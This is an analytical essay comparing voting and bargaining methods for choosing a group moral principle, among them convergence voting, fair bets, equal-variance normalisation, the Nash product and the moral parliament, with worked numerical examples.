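Maximal lotteries are not strategy-proof. Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that, by Gibbard's theorem, no method that always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists can be strategy-proof. Maximal lotteries also give minorities no share when there is a Condorcet winner, so the nine do no better than under majority rule.

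### Should chance choose a moral rule?

The best argument for random dictatorship is that over many decisions each view is chosen roughly in proportion to its support. In Example 2, the nine would never get their favourite principle under majority rule. If the group instead draws a new ballot for each of ten decisions, they can expect to get it four or five times, and the chance that they never get it is about 1 in 400.

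But repeated draws make the group inconsistent. A hospital that drew a ballot each morning might treat two patients with the same condition differently because they arrived on different days. The only reason it could give the second patient would be the luck of the draw, and both egalitarians and utilitarians would object. Drawing once and keeping the result avoids this, but then one side's principle decides every case, and the other side has had only a chance of winning.

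Brandl and colleagues suggest that whether a lottery is acceptable depends partly on how much it leaves to chance and how often the group repeats it. A small group that regularly votes on where to meet might welcome one, but many people would see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy. Choosing a principle for a hospital is much closer to the presidential case.

A lottery can also impose a fringe view on everyone. Suppose one agent in a thousand favours a principle that counts only the interests of property owners. That principle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a single draw and about a 63% chance of winning at least once in a thousand separate draws. The group could ignore any principle with less than, say, 5% of first places. But then someone whose favourite had 4% would do better to rank their second choice first, so the lottery would no longer encourage honest rankings,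 which was one of the main reasons to use it.

Maximal lotteries avoid most of these difficulties because they seldom need chance. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters and a standard model of political preferences, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with fifty. When no Condorcet winner exists, a majority prefers some other principle to whichever one the group adopts, so chance doesn't override a clear winner. A single draw is easier to defend then than in Example 2, where it would have a 45% chance of setting aside a principle that beats both rivals.

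## Does convergence voting remove the bias?

Trevorrow and Ajmeri suggest replacing their averaging step with convergence voting, which Bana and colleagues designed for elections. The method needs only comparisons between pairs of options. It never uses p as a number, so an analyst could write infinity as 10 or 100 without affecting the result.

### From comparisons to scores

Convergence voting is based on a hypothetical process in which the group provisionally adopts one principle. Someone proposes another at random, and a randomly chosen agent decides whether to switch. The group repeats this indefinitely. A principle's score is the share of time the group spends on it, and the principle with the highest score wins.

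Nobody has to run the process, because the scores follow from the rankings:

1. For each pair of principles, count how many agents prefer each one.
2. Divide each count by the number of agents times the number of rival principles, which is 20 × 2 = 40 in Example 2. This gives the chance of moving from one principle to the other in a single round.
3. Assign the remaining probability to staying put, which Bana and colleagues draw as a loop from the principle to itself.
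4. Find the scores that a further round would leave unchanged, known as the stationary distribution.

For Example 2, the chances are as follows.

| Current principle | Move to U | Move to M | Move to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 9/40 (stay) | 20/40 | 11/40 |
| M | 0 | 29/40 (stay) | 11/40 |
| E | 9/40 | 9/40 | 22/40 (stay) |

In the stationary distribution, as much probability flows into each principle as out of it. If u, m and e are the scores of U, M and E, this means 11(u + m) = 18e for E. The scores add up to 1, so e = 11/29, or about 0.38. For U, it means 9e = 31u, so u is about 0.11. That leaves about 0.51 for M.

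M therefore wins, even though a majority of the agents (eleven of twenty) rank E first. If U were not on the list, E would beat M by 0.55 to 0.45.

The calculation takes little computing power. Bana and colleagues show that the work grows in proportion to the number of agents and at most with the cube of the number of principles. A million agents and ten principles would require making about 100 million comparisons and solving a set of ten linear equations.

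### Why the loops are needed

The method is modelled on PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages. PageRank follows an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random, and scores each page by how often the surfer visits it. The obvious way to adapt this to voting is to divide the votes against each option by their total, so that the group always moves to a different option.

With two options, this version always gives a tie. If nineteen agents prefer E to M and one prefers M to E, the group still moves from E to M and back, spending half its time on each. In Example 2, this version gives E 0.43, M 0.35 and U 0.22. M does badly because the group leaves it every round, even though agents prefer another option to M in only eleven of the forty comparisons.

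*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) illustrates the fault with a sports fan who keeps switching to a team that has beaten their current one. In a five-team tournament, team A wins three of its four matches and loses only to team E, which wins no other match. The fan always leaves A for E, so A and E tie for first place. The loops correct this by making the group leave a principle less often when fewer agents object to it. Bana and colleagues prove that any larger common denominator would give the same result, so the designer can't influence the result by choosing the denominator, as they can by choosing the stopping threshold in HCVA.

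Dividing each of the simpler version's scores by the number of comparisons the option loses has the same effect. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* traces the resulting method, now called "fair bets", to Daniels, who proposed it for tournaments in 1969. Each time an agent prefers one option to another, the loser pays the winner a stake equal to the loser's score, and the scores are the stakes at which every option breaks even. In Example 2, M receives 9 × 0.379 + 20 × 0.110, or about 5.6, and pays 11 × 0.511, which is also about 5.6. The break-even equation is the same as the equation for the stationary distribution, so half a century of results about fair bets also apply to convergence voting.

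### Is it a negotiation?

Bana and colleagues also interpret the process as a negotiation. The group starts by dividing its support equally among the principles. In each round, every agent controls an equal share of each principle's support and splits that share into equal parts, one for each rival principle. The agent transfers a part to the rival if it prefers that rival, and otherwise leaves the part where it is.

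| Round | U | M | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.483 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.508 | 0.376 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.511 | 0.378 |

After one round, the scores are proportional to the Borda counts of 9, 29 and 22. This happens whenever all agents rank all the options. Later rounds give more weight to comparisons with principles that have done well, so an unpopular option usually affects the result less than it does under Borda.

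The negotiation does not show that M is a fair compromise, because other imaginary negotiations give other results. Bana and colleagues note that if agents moved all their support to their favourites, each option's score would be its share of first places. E would then win Example 2 by 0.55 to 0.45. A real egalitarian might well bargain that way, since she gains nothing by transferring support gradually.

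The story of random challenges has a similar weakness. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) studies an urn of balls, each labelled with an option. A random voter draws two balls and relabels the one she likes less to match the other, and occasionally a ball gets a random label. If there is a Condorcet winner and random relabelling is rare, a large enough urn ends up filled almost entirely with the winner's label. In Example 2, the Condorcet winner is E. Both processes let random members choose between pairs of options, yet they favour different principles, so a group would need some other reason to prefer one process over the other.

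### How U helps M

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* describes a way to remove an option and redistribute its comparisons so that the remaining options keep the same relative scores. This is one of the properties that characterise fair bets, and it shows exactly how U changes the result.

Nine agents prefer U to E. Of the 31 votes against U, 20 are for M and 11 are for E, so removing U gives M about 5.8 more votes against E (9 × 20/31). E gains no votes against M, because nobody prefers U to M. E wins the direct vote 11 to 9, but after the redistribution M wins by about 14.8 to 11.

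Bana and colleagues defend this influence much as Maskin defends it for the Borda count. In their example, C beats B by 11 to 9, but B beats the unpopular option A by 16 to 4, and C beats A by only 12 to 8. Convergence voting selects B by 0.43 to 0.40, but would select C if A were removed. They argue that the comparisons with A are evidence that B's supporters feel more strongly. The same doubt applies to their argument as to Maskin's.

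### What the rule guarantees

Convergence voting treats agents alike, because it uses only the number of agents on each side. It is also neutral between options, as Csató (2015), in *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods*, confirms for fair bets. Bana and colleagues prove that no agent is a dictator and that an option scores higher than another if every agent prefers it. (The proof overlooks one case, in which both options score zero because everyone's favourite is a third.)

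A principle that all agents rank first gets a score of 1, because the group never leaves it. Convergence voting therefore satisfies unanimity, but HCVA as described does not.

Bana and colleagues say that their method is "not monotonic", meaning that the winner can change when agents reorder the options below it. This problem is less serious than the term suggests. In their example, four agents rank B first, A second and C third. If they swap A and C, the winner changes from B to C, although nobody has changed B's rank. This also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

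Convergence voting does satisfy the ordinary criterion that more support never hurts a principle. If an agent moves a principle M up its ranking and keeps the others in the same order, the group becomes more likely to move to M and less likely to leave it. M's standing relative to every rival therefore improves or stays the same.

More surprisingly, two principles can keep their order in the group's ranking even when every agent reverses its own. Suppose that, in a group of twenty, 12 agents prefer M to E, 14 prefer E to U, and M and U tie at 10 each. The scores are 0.38 for M, 0.37 for E and 0.25 for U. If every agent reverses its ranking, U wins with 0.43, but M still leads E, by 0.30 to 0.28. The group therefore ranks M above E whether 12 agents prefer M to E or 12 prefer E to M. *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010), which considers fair bets as a way to count ballots,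 also notes this failure.

With two principles, a reversal swaps their scores, whereas HCVA would still select the same p. With three principles, the same principle can't win outright both before and after a reversal, though the other two may be in the wrong order.

Csató also proves that, under fair bets, two groups can each rank one option at least as high as another while the merged group ranks it lower. This can happen even if every pair of options is compared the same number of times. The Borda count avoids both this problem and the reversal problem. *Paired Comparisons Analysis*, which compares several ranking methods for tournaments, concludes that fair bets performs quite well but fails some arguably important properties.

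### Can agents still gain by lying?

Bana and colleagues acknowledge that agents can lie about their rankings to get a better result. But they argue that agents will find it harder under convergence voting than under the Borda count to defeat a rival by ranking it below options that hardly anyone wants.

In one example, 15 of 25 voters rank the options C, B, A and the other ten prefer B to both rivals. Under the Borda count, B wins if six of the ten rank C last. Under convergence voting, nine must do so. If the list also includes two even less popular options, D and E, two voters are enough under Borda and four under convergence voting. (A further example, with 20 voters, contains an error. Bana and colleagues report that C wins, but solving the equations gives B 0.406 and C 0.400.)

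These figures support the claim, but they also show that a longer list makes lying more effective. Adding two options that nobody ranks first reduced the number of liars needed from nine to four. A list of all values of p from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.1 would have 91 options, giving agents many that they could falsely rank above a strong rival.

The same tactic could have produced the rankings in Example 2. Suppose the nine prefer E to U, so their true ranking is M, E, U. If everyone is honest, E wins by 0.55 to 0.45. But if four of the nine claim to prefer U to E, M wins by 0.48 to 0.47. Three would be enough under the Borda count. If all nine lie, the reports are the same as those in Example 2, so the group can't tell whether M won because it is a compromise or because the nine lied.

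If the nine are honest, the egalitarians can lie instead. When seven of the eleven egalitarians pretend to prefer U to M, E beats M by 0.38 to 0.37. The Borda count is slightly harder to manipulate here, since eight of them would have to lie. In these examples, lying to defeat a Condorcet winner is harder under convergence voting than under the Borda count, but lying to restore one is easier, as one might expect of a method between Borda and Condorcet.

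### Near-copies on the list

Suppose a group of twenty agents is choosing between E and M. Eleven prefer E and nine prefer M, so E scores 0.55. If the designer splits E into two copies that each agent likes equally, a group that has adopted M has 22 ways to leave it, eleven for each copy, while each copy still has only nine votes against it. The copies' joint score is then 22/(22 + 9), or 0.71. With ten copies, it would be 0.92.

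This does not change the winner, since each of the two copies scores 0.35 and M scores 0.29. But it matters if the group uses the scores as shares, as Bana and colleagues suggest for dividing seats in a parliament, because a party could then gain seats by splitting in two.

Near-copies can also change the winner when there are three or more principles. In Example 2, let U be p = 1, M be p = 2 and E be p = infinity, and suppose the designer adds 10, 20 and 50 to the list. The eleven agents prefer higher values of p. The nine rank 2 first and 1 second, followed by 10, 20, 50 and infinity. Infinity now beats 2 by 0.196 to 0.191, although no agent has changed its view of the original three principles. Under the Borda count, 2 would still win with this list, but infinity would win if the designer also added a fourth value, such as 100. A Condorcet method would select infinity with any of these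 lists.

Adding options at the other end has the opposite effect. If the designer instead adds 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, all agents rank these below 2 but above 1, and the nine still rank infinity last, then 2 wins by 0.58 to 0.20.

The p scale makes such lists easy to produce by accident. In the European data of Lera-Leri and colleagues, a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 would include several near-copies of the egalitarian principle. Equal steps in 1/p would put half the list between 1 and 2. Convergence voting does not use the distances between values of p, but the designer still has to decide how to space the list, so the choice of scale that biased the average can also bias the vote.

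### Applying it to p

Convergence voting requires a list of values and each agent's ranking of them. Example 1 gives only each agent's favourite value, which isn't a complete ranking. If the list is 1, 1.5, 2 and infinity and preferences are single-peaked, the agents who favour 1 and infinity have one possible ranking each, and those who favour 1.5 and 2 have three possible rankings each. In all nine combinations, 1.5 wins with a score between 0.33 and 0.39, and the median gives the same result.

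That result depends on having 1.5 on the list. Without it, the winner is whichever of 1 and 2 the agent who favours 1.5 likes better. Example 1 does not include that preference, so the group would have to ask the agent.

With many values, asking for full rankings may be unrealistic, so agents can leave some pairs uncompared. Convergence voting then counts those agents as content to stay with whichever principle the group currently holds. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) describes a closely related method that instead uses the proportion of votes among the agents who compared the pair. The two methods give the same result when every agent compares every pair.

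Bana and colleagues illustrate the difference with twenty voters. All twenty compare C with A and with B, and C beats A by 12 to 8 and B by 11 to 9. Only five compare A and B, and four of them prefer B. Rank Centrality treats this 4 to 1 vote like a 16 to 4 vote, so B wins. Convergence voting gives it less weight, so C wins by 0.40 to 0.38. This seems right for principles, since a few agents with strong views about the difference between p = 10 and p = 20 shouldn't count as much as a whole group.

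The two papers also have different purposes. Negahban and colleagues assume that each item has a hidden worth, and that its chance of winning a comparison is its worth divided by the combined worth of the pair. Their method estimates those worths. In a simulation with 400 items, it was about as accurate as the standard statistical estimator. This is evidence that the method recovers a true ranking when one exists, so it would suit a group that treats its members' views as evidence about the correct principle. Bana and colleagues say they want a good combination of preferences, whatever the objective qualities of the options, so their method is a compromise solution in Robinson's sense.

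Missing comparisons can let one agent decide the result. Suppose the utilitarians compare only values up to 2, the egalitarians compare only values from 5 upwards, and one agent says it prefers 2 to 5. The group can then move from the higher values to the lower ones but never back, so the lower values end up with the whole score. Bana and colleagues warn voters about this and suggest ignoring comparisons that too few people make, though the designer would then have to choose another threshold.

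Nobody appears to have tested convergence voting on principle preferences. Trevorrow and Ajmeri leave it for future work, and their survey data would allow only a limited test, because they cover two principles, and convergence voting between two options is the same as majority rule. In the five countries whose answers their paper prints, 6,130 respondents gave the egalitarian answer and 1,829 the utilitarian one. The egalitarian principle wins with a score of 0.77, so the group would adopt p = infinity.

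If an analyst converted the score of 0.77 into an intermediate p, the choice of scale would again decide the result, since the formula 1/(1 − x) gives about 4.4 and 1/(1 − x)² gives about 19. To choose an intermediate principle without such a formula, the group would have to add it to the list and ask the agents to rank it.

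## What changes if agents can say how strongly they prefer a principle?

Rankings don't show how strongly agents prefer one principle to another. Suppose the agents in Example 2 also score the principles, giving 1 to their favourite and 0 to the one they like least.

| Number of agents | E | M | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An egalitarian who scores M at 0.1 is indifferent between M for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of E and a 90% chance of U. Such scores let us compare gaps within one agent's view. For each of the eleven, the step from M to E is nine times as large as the step from U to M.

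### Why a sum needs a common unit

The scores don't let us compare one agent's gaps with another's. An agent who multiplies all its scores by ten still has the same preferences, so the scores can't show whether E matters more to an egalitarian than M does to one of the nine. In an example from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020), even complete knowledge of Alice's and Bob's preferences doesn't tell us whether the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob.

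Adding up the scores in the table gives E 11 points, M 10.1 and U 4.5. But if just one of the nine agents doubles its scores, M wins with 11.1. An egalitarian can then multiply its own scores by a hundred, and so on.

Even an honest agent can dominate the total when a group adds up preference scores. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord write mainly about one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they intend their arguments to apply to groups too. They imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If she assumes that the two theories agree on the value of a life, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. Similarly, if a group added up unadjusted scores, one member in a million with such a view could determine the principle for everyone.

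### Equal range and equal variance

The usual remedy is to rescale everyone's scores so that each agent has equal influence. The simplest version gives every agent the same range, from 0 to 1, as the table already does. E then wins by 11 to 10.1.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object that giving theories equal ranges ignores everything between the extremes. They imagine a woman with 1% credence in a theory that sorts all acts into permitted and forbidden, and 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer at her door asks where her family is. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the second, so she must not lie. Ordinary decisions almost always span the first theory's full range but only a tiny part of the second's.

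They propose giving every agent the same variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. In Example 2, the standard deviation is 0.450 for each of the eleven agents and 0.408 for each of the nine. Subtracting each agent's mean from its scores and dividing by that agent's standard deviation gives the following scores.

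| | E | M | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 11 | 1.41 | −0.59 | −0.82 |
| Each of the 9 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Total | 4.47 | **4.50** | −8.97 |

M now wins by a tiny margin. When the group moves from E to M, each egalitarian loses 0.9 of its range and each of the nine gains its whole range. M therefore wins if an egalitarian's range counts for less than 10/11, or 0.909, of the range of one of the nine. This ratio is 1 under equal range and 0.908, just below the threshold, under equal variance.

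### The case for variance

One argument for variance is that an agent that gives every principle the same score does not affect how the principles rank when scores are summed. We can therefore measure an agent's say by how far its scores are from the nearest set of identical scores. If we treat three scores as the coordinates of a point in space, this straight-line distance is proportional to their standard deviation. Agents whose scores have equal variance are therefore equally far from having no say.

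But there are other ways to measure distance, from the same family as the distance formula for combining judgements. Straight-line distance is the case p = 2. At p = 1, an equal say means an equal average distance from the agent's median score, and at p = infinity it means an equal range. In Example 2, M wins if the analyst measures distance with p = 1.5 or 2, and E wins with p = 1, 3 or infinity. A group that wants to choose p by this method must therefore first choose a p for measuring distance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer 2 because it is the only value that treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously correct. An egalitarian who objects to p = 2 as a moral principle seems to have little reason to accept it as the measure of distance.

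Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power. If we know nothing about how the rest of the weight is divided among the theories, a tiny increase in one theory's weight should improve the expected result, by that theory's own standards, by the same amount whichever theory receives it. They prove that only equal variance achieves this if the improvement is measured in the same units that decide the result. If we count only the chance of changing the result, and not the value of the change, we should instead equalise the average gap between two options. With three options, this is the same as equalising the range, so E wins. Counting the value of the change seems right, since an agent would rather be decisive about something important to it. But the argument assumes we know nothing about everybody else, and the members of a council usually know a good deal about each other.

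The result also depends on which principles are on the list. If the group drops U, both methods reduce to a majority vote, which E wins. If the designer adds a second copy of M, equal variance selects E by 5.39 to 2.72. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord partly avoid this problem by normalising over all the options a person might ever face, weighted by how likely she initially thought she was to face them. This also stops her from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A over a series of decisions. They admit that the calculation would be hard, and say that they are describing the right choice rather than a procedure for reaching it. But a group needs a procedure, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each possible principle.

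Rescaling doesn't make agents honest either. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every such method can be manipulated by lying if it never picks an option that everyone likes less than another, unless one party dictates the result. With equal variance, a single egalitarian can make E win by claiming that M is as bad as U. An agent has the most influence over the choice between E and M if it puts them at opposite ends of its scale and U halfway between. The nine already do this when they report their preferences honestly. If the eleven did it too, all agents would have the same influence and E would win, as it does in a majority vote.

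### Bargaining and the disagreement point

Bargaining theory can use strengths of preference without a common unit. Nash (1950) proposed that bargainers should settle on the option that maximises the product of their gains:

(u_1(a) − d_1) × (u_2(a) − d_2) × … × (u_n(a) − d_n)

Here u_i(a) is the value of option a to agent i, and d_i is the value agent i gets if the talks fail. Together, the values d_i form the disagreement point. An option is eligible only if it leaves no agent worse off than disagreement would. If an agent multiplies all its scores by ten, every option's product becomes ten times as large, so the winner doesn't change.

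Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The result must not depend on the units used to measure anyone's strength of preference, no other option may be better for someone and worse for nobody, identical bargainers must do equally well, and removing an option that would not have won must not change the result. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the rule to moral theories in one person's mind. It raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory, which is unnecessary for a group of agents who count equally.

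Moral theories in one person's mind don't literally negotiate, so it is unclear what would count as a failure to reach agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three answers: every theory gets the option it ranks lowest, the person takes the option ranked highest by a theory drawn at random, or the person falls back on something fixed in advance, such as doing nothing. A group choosing a principle faces the same question.

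Suppose that disagreement gives each agent in Example 2 its worst principle. E and U then both have a product of zero, because the nine gain nothing from E and the eleven gain nothing from U. M's product is 0.1 to the eleventh power, which is tiny but positive, so M wins. M would still win if a thousand egalitarians valued it at 0.001 and only one agent were on the other side. This disagreement point in effect lets every agent veto its worst principle.

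If the agents instead draw a random agent's favourite principle when they fail to agree, the draw is worth 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.595 to each of the eleven and 0.45 to each of the nine. The nine would refuse E, and the eleven would refuse M and U, so no single principle is acceptable to all.

The last column of the next table shows what happens if the group can also agree on a lottery between principles, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow.

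| If the talks fail | Single principle | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent gets its worst of the three | M | E 50%, M 50% |
| Each agent gets the worse of E and M | None: both products are 0 | E 55%, M 45% |
| A random agent gets its favourite | None acceptable to all | E 55%, M 45% |
| The group keeps U | M | E 22.5%, M 77.5% |
| The group keeps E | E | E 100% |

The second row follows a suggestion by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt to calculate the disagreement point without options that are worse for everyone than another option, so that they can't influence the result. All twenty agents prefer M to U, so the calculation excludes U, and M no longer wins.

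The fourth row shows that an agent's bargaining position depends on how acceptable it finds the outcome if bargaining fails. The nine value U at 0.5 and the eleven value it at 0, so failure would be worse for the eleven and they must concede more. Real negotiations may well work this way, but it is hard to defend as a way to choose a moral principle, since the egalitarians do worse merely because the group happened to start with U.

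### Objections to the Nash product

Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so each further gain to an agent counts for less than the last, which favours compromises. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a donor who can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many such donors want to split the money, and the Nash product can justify doing so. But it ranks an equal split no higher than a coin toss for the whole sum if both have the same expected value on each theory, and few people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss.

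A preference for compromise is also a moral position. On a scale of inequality aversion like the health economists' ε, the Nash product has the value 1, between utilitarianism (0) and egalitarianism (infinity). A committed utilitarian or egalitarian could object that the group already assumes a middle principle when it uses the Nash product to decide whether to adopt one.

Another difficulty is that the result depends on which decisions the group treats as a single choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between two moral theories that disagree on both choices, one giving most weight to reducing extinction risk and the other to not killing. If she treats the choices separately, maximizing the Nash product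 means tossing a coin for each. If she treats them as one choice, it means letting the two die and funding work to reduce extinction risk, which follows each theory on the choice to which it gives the most weight.

A city choosing principles for its hospital and metro would face the same problem. If half its citizens cared mainly about having an egalitarian hospital and half mainly about having a utilitarian metro, a joint negotiation could satisfy both groups, whereas separate negotiations would end in coin tosses. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore change the outcome by combining or separating the decisions.

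In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is worse than adding up suitably normalised scores. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls this an open question.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends bargaining with a different disagreement point, modelled on a market. It treats each moral theory as the owner of a share of a person's resources equal to her credence in that theory. Each share is spent as its theory recommends unless the theories can strike a better deal. If the resources can't be divided, each theory gets a lottery ticket instead.

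In one example, flooding threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. On one theory the animals count equally, and on the other a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking the giraffes' shaft saves all ten, which is worth 10 on both theories. Blocking the canaries' shaft saves all twenty, which is worth 20 on the first theory and 5 on the second. A fair lottery between these options is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft saves some of each animal, which is worth 16 and 8, so it is better than the lottery on both theories.

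In Example 2 there is no such deal, and the tickets give E a 55% chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether to hold the lottery in such cases. One finds randomising plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to adopt the option with the best chance, which would be E. They also suggest that people bundle everything they can decide now into a single choice. That helps Jenny more than it helps a council, whose members may disagree about what to put on the agenda.

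### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) proposed, only as a metaphor, handling moral uncertainty by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Before a vote, delegates may trade their votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. A minority then always has something to trade, while under majority rule a bloc with 51% could ignore everyone else.

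Without any deals, this is the same as drawing a ballot at random. Negotiation lets strength of preference affect the result. Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, and 60% spread over three theories that all consider the pie wrong. If nobody trades, the pie has a 40% chance of being chosen. But the delegates for human welfare have little at stake, since for them the pie is only a somewhat nicer dinner. In exchange for their votes against the pie, the others could offer them votes on a motion they care about more. Each delegate compares only its own gains and losses, so no one has to measure a pig's suffering against Kira's enjoyment on a common scale.

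The same trade could work between citizens choosing principles for a hospital and a metro. It can't work in Example 2 as it stands, because there is only one motion and the two sides have nothing else to exchange.

Deals are also hard to enforce. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tried to model the parliament as a game and found that proportional chances invites free-riding. Suppose 40 delegates support one option, and two groups of 30 each have a favourite that nobody else likes. Both smaller groups value their own favourite at 1, a fourth option at 0.7 and the rest at 0. Each can expect 0.3 if both vote for their favourites, or 0.42 if both vote for the fourth option. But a group that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it can expect 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51, so both are tempted to break it. Real parties can build a reputation for keeping deals over many votes,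 but a group that chooses a principle once would need binding agreements.

Moore and colleagues tried versions in which the groups vote in turn, but the outcome could depend on who went first. They chose the Nash product as their model of agreement because it always produces a result.

### What people consider a good compromise

Moore and colleagues then tested whether people's intuitions fit the Nash product or the sum. Participants read about a health department considering three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. In one case, a proposal cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

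The main test used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed. Some participants saw only text. Others also saw a chart whose largest area marked the largest sum, a chart whose largest volume marked the largest product, or both. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants and produced 216 answers to the 18 scenarios. A participant who guessed at random would pick each proposal a third of the time.

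| | Text only | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the largest product | 54% | 67–76% |
| Chose the largest sum | 17% | 11–18% |

People thus favoured the product even when their chart highlighted the sum, and they also preferred it to the rule that maximises the smallest benefit. This is good evidence that most participants didn't simply add up benefits, but weaker evidence that they multiplied them. Moore and colleagues also considered a sum with a penalty for inequality. At two moderate settings of the penalty, this rule picked the same proposal as the product in every scenario, so the experiment can't show which of the two people were following.

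The product's prediction also depends on the disagreement point. The researchers measured benefits from zero, which is natural if the alternative is to do nothing. If the alternative had been $100 worse for everyone, the first proposal in the example would have had the larger product, about 4.1 million compared with 3.4 million. The wording may also have mattered, because "compromise" suggests that every group should get something. The participants were experienced online workers in the United States, and only 646 of the 3,239 who took a preliminary chart-reading test passed.

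A group choosing among principles may have to decide whether eleven people who value M at 0.1 should give way to nine who value it at 1. Participants in these scenarios didn't face that kind of decision, because the three groups were equally large and their benefits came in dollars, days, minutes or years, which participants could compare directly.

Moore and colleagues gave the same task to five language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest of which dated from early 2024. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the largest product 83% to 93% of the time and never chose the largest sum. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus behaved similarly, while the oldest model, davinci-002, did no better than chance. Surprisingly, when one proposal had both the largest sum and the largest product, GPT-4 was usually less likely than people to choose it. People who saw charts chose it 64% to 76% of the time.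 GPT-4, which read descriptions of the calculations instead, chose it only 40% to 45% of the time, or 65% when it read about the product alone. It could usually identify the largest sum or product when asked, so arithmetic doesn't explain the gap.

The two rules may seldom disagree in practice. Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing collections of moral judgements. The rules gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in the first, 3 of 291 in the second and 89 of 12,600 in the third. These figures are rough because they depend on how one turns the judgements into numbers.

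## Does the group have to settle on one principle?

All the methods so far choose a single principle, so in Example 2 at least nine agents don't get their first choice. A group could try to avoid this by applying several principles to the same decision, or by letting people with similar views make separate agreements.

### Several principles in one formula

In 2016 González-Pachón and Romero combined the three principles they associate with Bentham, Rawls and Marx. Their method looks for the consensus that minimises

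λ₁ × total disagreement + λ₂ × largest disagreement + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) × inequality of disagreement

The inequality term adds up the differences in gaps between each pair of agents. It stands in for Marx's strict equality, which the agents usually can't achieve. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 1, and giving all the weight to one term yields a pure principle. With any other weights, each principle may be satisfied less fully, and the method can measure this loss, which González-Pachón and Romero call the "degree of sacrifice".

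The best argument for such a mixture is that a pure principle allows no loss by its own standard, however small, in exchange for an improvement by another principle's standard. Under a pure utilitarian rule, the group can't accept a 1% increase in total disagreement to halve the largest disagreement, although many utilitarians would make that concession to keep the peace.

Salas-Molina and colleagues extended the idea to any list of values of p. Their method multiplies the distance U_p for each value by a weight, then adds up the results. They intended this to let each stakeholder choose a principle, with weights that could reflect how many people support each one.

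### The hidden bias in equal weights

When tested on the Lycksele forest data with equal weights on p = 1 (utilitarian) and p = infinity (egalitarian), the method produced exactly the pure utilitarian consensus. At its lowest, the p = 1 term is 184.17 and the p = infinity term is 4, so the egalitarian term was too small to affect the result.

The terms differ so much because one is a sum and the other is a single gap. Each of the seven people filled in a table of 25 comparisons, so the p = 1 term adds up 175 gaps (including the zeros where a criterion is compared with itself). Reducing the largest gap by 2 points, from 6 to 4, adds about 14 to the sum, so the result is worse under the formula. With more people or more criteria, the imbalance would usually be greater.

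Part of the problem is the definition of the worst-served member. *Aggregation of preferences in participatory forest planning with multiple criteria* (Nordström, Romero and colleagues, 2009), the source of the data, used the largest total disagreement of any one person, not the largest gap on a single comparison. On that definition, the egalitarian term could not have been lower than about 26, a seventh of 184.17. Total disagreement is also closer to what most egalitarians care about, which is people who fare badly overall.

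Equal weights can favour the egalitarian consensus over the utilitarian one. For the five judgements used earlier (0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1), weighting all three of González-Pachón and Romero's terms equally gives 0.5, the same as the pure egalitarian consensus. Five agents form ten pairs, so the inequality term dominates here.

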